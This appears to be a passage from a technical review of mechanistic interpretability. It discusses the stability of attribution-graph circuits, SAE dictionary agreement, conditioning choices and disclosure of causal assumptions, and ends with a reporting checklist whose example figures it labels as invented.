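The cutoffs for pruning an attribution graph are a matter of judgement. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) computes one graph per prompt and prunes it with several combinations of node and edge thresholds. An edge's stability is the share of the pruned graphs that contain it, and the consensus circuit contains only the edges found in all of them. Some combinations must pair a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and others the reverse. Otherwise each graph contains the next stricter one, and the consensus is just the strictest graph.

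The pruned graphs differed considerably across the nine combinations. Their average Jaccard overlap (the number of edges two graphs share, divided by the number found in at least one of them) was 0.33 on 50 prompts in Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 on 20 prompts in Llama 3.2 1B.

Parekh then patched the consensus nodes with their activations from a prompt that had a different answer. Over 20 prompts, this moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average. Patching the same number of random nodes moved it by 6.8, and patching every node in any of the pruned graphs moved it by 34.2. Patching nodes matched to the consensus nodes on influence moved it by 1.6, less than patching random nodes did, which is unexpected if influence predicts the effects of patching well.

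This is reasonable evidence that the consensus nodes matter as a group, but it doesn't test the edges between them. For edges, Parekh reports a rank correlation of only 0.29 between stability and the approximate effect of ablation, using a simpler version with three thresholds. Stability is also partly redundant with the influence values already in the graph. Pruning keeps the most influential edges, so it is unsurprising that edges that survived all 25 combinations in a larger grid had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one.

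More importantly for claims about influence, *CIRCUS* holds the same things fixed in every pruned graph, because all the graphs come from one original with the same frozen attention patterns and error nodes. The invented edge from the plural-noun feature to the plural-verb feature would be 3 in every graph that contained it, even if letting attention respond changed the effect to 3.6.

#### Samples and prompts

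Saadatinia and colleagues repeated their search on two random draws of example prompts. The edges from the two draws overlapped by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They overlapped less with the edges from the original split of the data, averaging 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy.

The choice of contrasting prompts mattered even more. The method keeps edges that are more common on prompts with the target behaviour than on ordinary ones. When the ordinary prompts came from a general web corpus, the overlap with the original edges fell to 0.07 for toxicity and zero for sycophancy. The sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions, so comparing them with web text doesn't separate sycophancy from the question format.

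In the two random draws, the steering directions stayed very similar (average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97) even though the edges changed. Each direction is an average over many features, so replacing some of them changes it little. A stable effect on behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the individual edges are stable.

Variation between samples and variation between prompts need different responses. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, greatly reduced variation between samples with a better search method. They attribute variation between prompts to the model itself, because differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also finds limited overlap between circuits for variants of one task, and proposes grouping examples by similar computation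 before searching for a circuit in each group. If the plural-noun feature drives the verb in one kind of sentence but not in another, averaging over both would hide the difference.

Some features recur across prompts. Palit and colleagues found that the features that best predicted a probe's score appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Selection probably explains part of this, since a rarely active feature can't predict much. Recurrence also doesn't guarantee that a feature represents the concept being probed. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text. Palit and colleagues counted only features, so the links between them might still differ from prompt to prompt.

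#### Dictionaries

A second dictionary, trained on the same model from a different random start, often lacks an exact copy of the source or target feature. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70m from six random starts and tried to reconstruct the attribution graph from one start using the features from another. Matching features one to one recovered 22% of the whole graph, measured by squared weights. Expressing each feature as a combination of several from the other dictionary recovered 57%.

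For links between features that were active on a given token, such combinations recovered 85% when they could also use the other dictionary's inactive features, but only 47% when restricted to its active ones. Restoring the tenth of inactive features nearest the activation cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. A link that seems to vanish in a new dictionary may therefore still be there, spread over several features or running through one just below the cutoff.

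*Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that duplicate features can also inflate the usual scores for consistency between dictionaries, so researchers should remove duplicates before comparing. Agreement probably depends on the layer too. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared two dictionaries, one twice the size of the other, in a transformer trained on molecules. The dictionaries matched best in layer 1, where more than 80% of the smaller one's features had a close counterpart in the larger one.

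#### What is held fixed

Fewer studies vary the conditioning set itself. The comparison of noising and denoising by Vaidyanathan and colleagues comes close to doing so for attention heads. The two rankings of heads agreed less in larger models than in GPT-2 small, with a correlation of only 0.15 for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for a year-comparison task in GPT-2 XL. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* changed both the replacement values and the way of combining results across prompts for a Llama model, and the new circuit's overlap with the typical one fell to 0.086. Both studies concern effects on the model's output.

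Li's study comes closest for pairs of features. It uses TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each token, so changing one source can push other features above or below the cutoff. A standard attribution graph keeps the original list of active features, while Li's *margin graph* adds the predicted changes to every feature's score and selects the top ones again.

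In Pythia-70m, setting one layer 3 feature to zero changed which layer 4 features were active 84% of the time. The table gives the median error in the predicted change, where an error of 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

| Change to the source | TopK, original list kept | TopK, list selected again |
|---|---|---|
| set to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| halved | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| reduced by 10% | 0.017 | 0.010 |

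For a ReLU SAE, which has no such competition between features, the errors after setting a source to zero were 0.075 and 0.022. Much of the sensitivity to what is held fixed therefore came from the dictionary's selection rule rather than the language model. Letting attention weights respond as well helped only slightly. Li changed one token at a time and measured the effect on the same token one layer later, so the experiment did not test how attention carries influence between tokens.

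The new list predicted the features more accurately but the model's output less accurately. Li inserted both sets of predicted features back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.146 with the original list and 0.285 with the new one, while predicting no change gave 0.237. Features that enter or leave the list make large jumps. In the real model, changes in the SAE's reconstruction error cancel much of these jumps, but Li's test kept that error fixed. Whether to freeze the list therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict a feature or the output.

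No published study appears to vary the whole conditioning set for a link between two features. Researchers could do this for one pair by either freezing or releasing each of four things: the features between source and target, attention patterns, normalisation and error nodes. With 16 combinations and five replacement values for the source, each prompt would need 80 runs, which takes little compute for a small model. They should group the results by the effect measured, since releasing the features between source and target measures a different effect from freezing them.

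### Disclosing the assumptions

Readers can check the list of conditioning sets only if a paper states its assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers rarely do. Two coders assessed 30 papers for *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the evidence would establish the causal claim. Neither coder found a paper with a section devoted to these assumptions.

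The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Readers can seldom tell from an abstract whether a paper has a particular section, so this result is weak evidence about the papers themselves. In a smaller audit, a single coder also searched the main texts of ten papers. None had a dedicated section, but six discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random and don't claim to estimate how common the problem is.

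They also found that papers often report a validation measure as if it established the causal claim. In the larger audit, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers did this, depending on how disagreements between coders were settled. One example is a paper that steers a model with an SAE feature and treats the change in behaviour as proof that the feature is one of the model's own basic units. Steering shows that the direction has an effect, but not that another dictionary would contain the same feature. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one.

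Lin and Liu want authors to

- state in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association
- name the strategy that is supposed to establish a causal claim
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. The fourth item is the best protection against this, because it requires a result that could have come out differently. For a link between two features, the Attribution Contract overlaps with these sections because it requires authors to state what stays fixed.

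### A reporting checklist

The examples in this checklist use invented figures for "The dogs that the woman sees". The singular sentence has "dog" in place of "dogs".

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | The direct effect of the plural-noun feature on "dogs" on the input to the plural-verb feature on "sees", through copying by one attention head |
| Prompts | 200 sentences of this form, including those on which the model chose the wrong verb |
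| Change to the source | From 4 to 0.2, its value in the singular sentence |
| Held fixed | Attention patterns, normalisation, error nodes and all other features |
| Allowed to respond | Only the target's input |
| Result under each suitable set | −2.85 with the attention pattern from the plural sentence; −1.20 with the pattern from the singular one |
| Changes of sign or rank | No change of sign; the source ranks first of 30 candidates with the plural pattern and third with the singular one |
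| Results for other questions | −3.5 when the attention pattern can respond |
| Negative controls | Equally large changes to 100 other features active on "dogs" have a median effect of 0.1 |
| Other dictionaries | The link appears in two of three; in the third, two features share it |
| Unseen confounders | Not a concern for this intervention; for a regression, give the robustness value and the worst case |
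| Not ruled out | Different effects in longer sentences; backup features that were inactive on these prompts |
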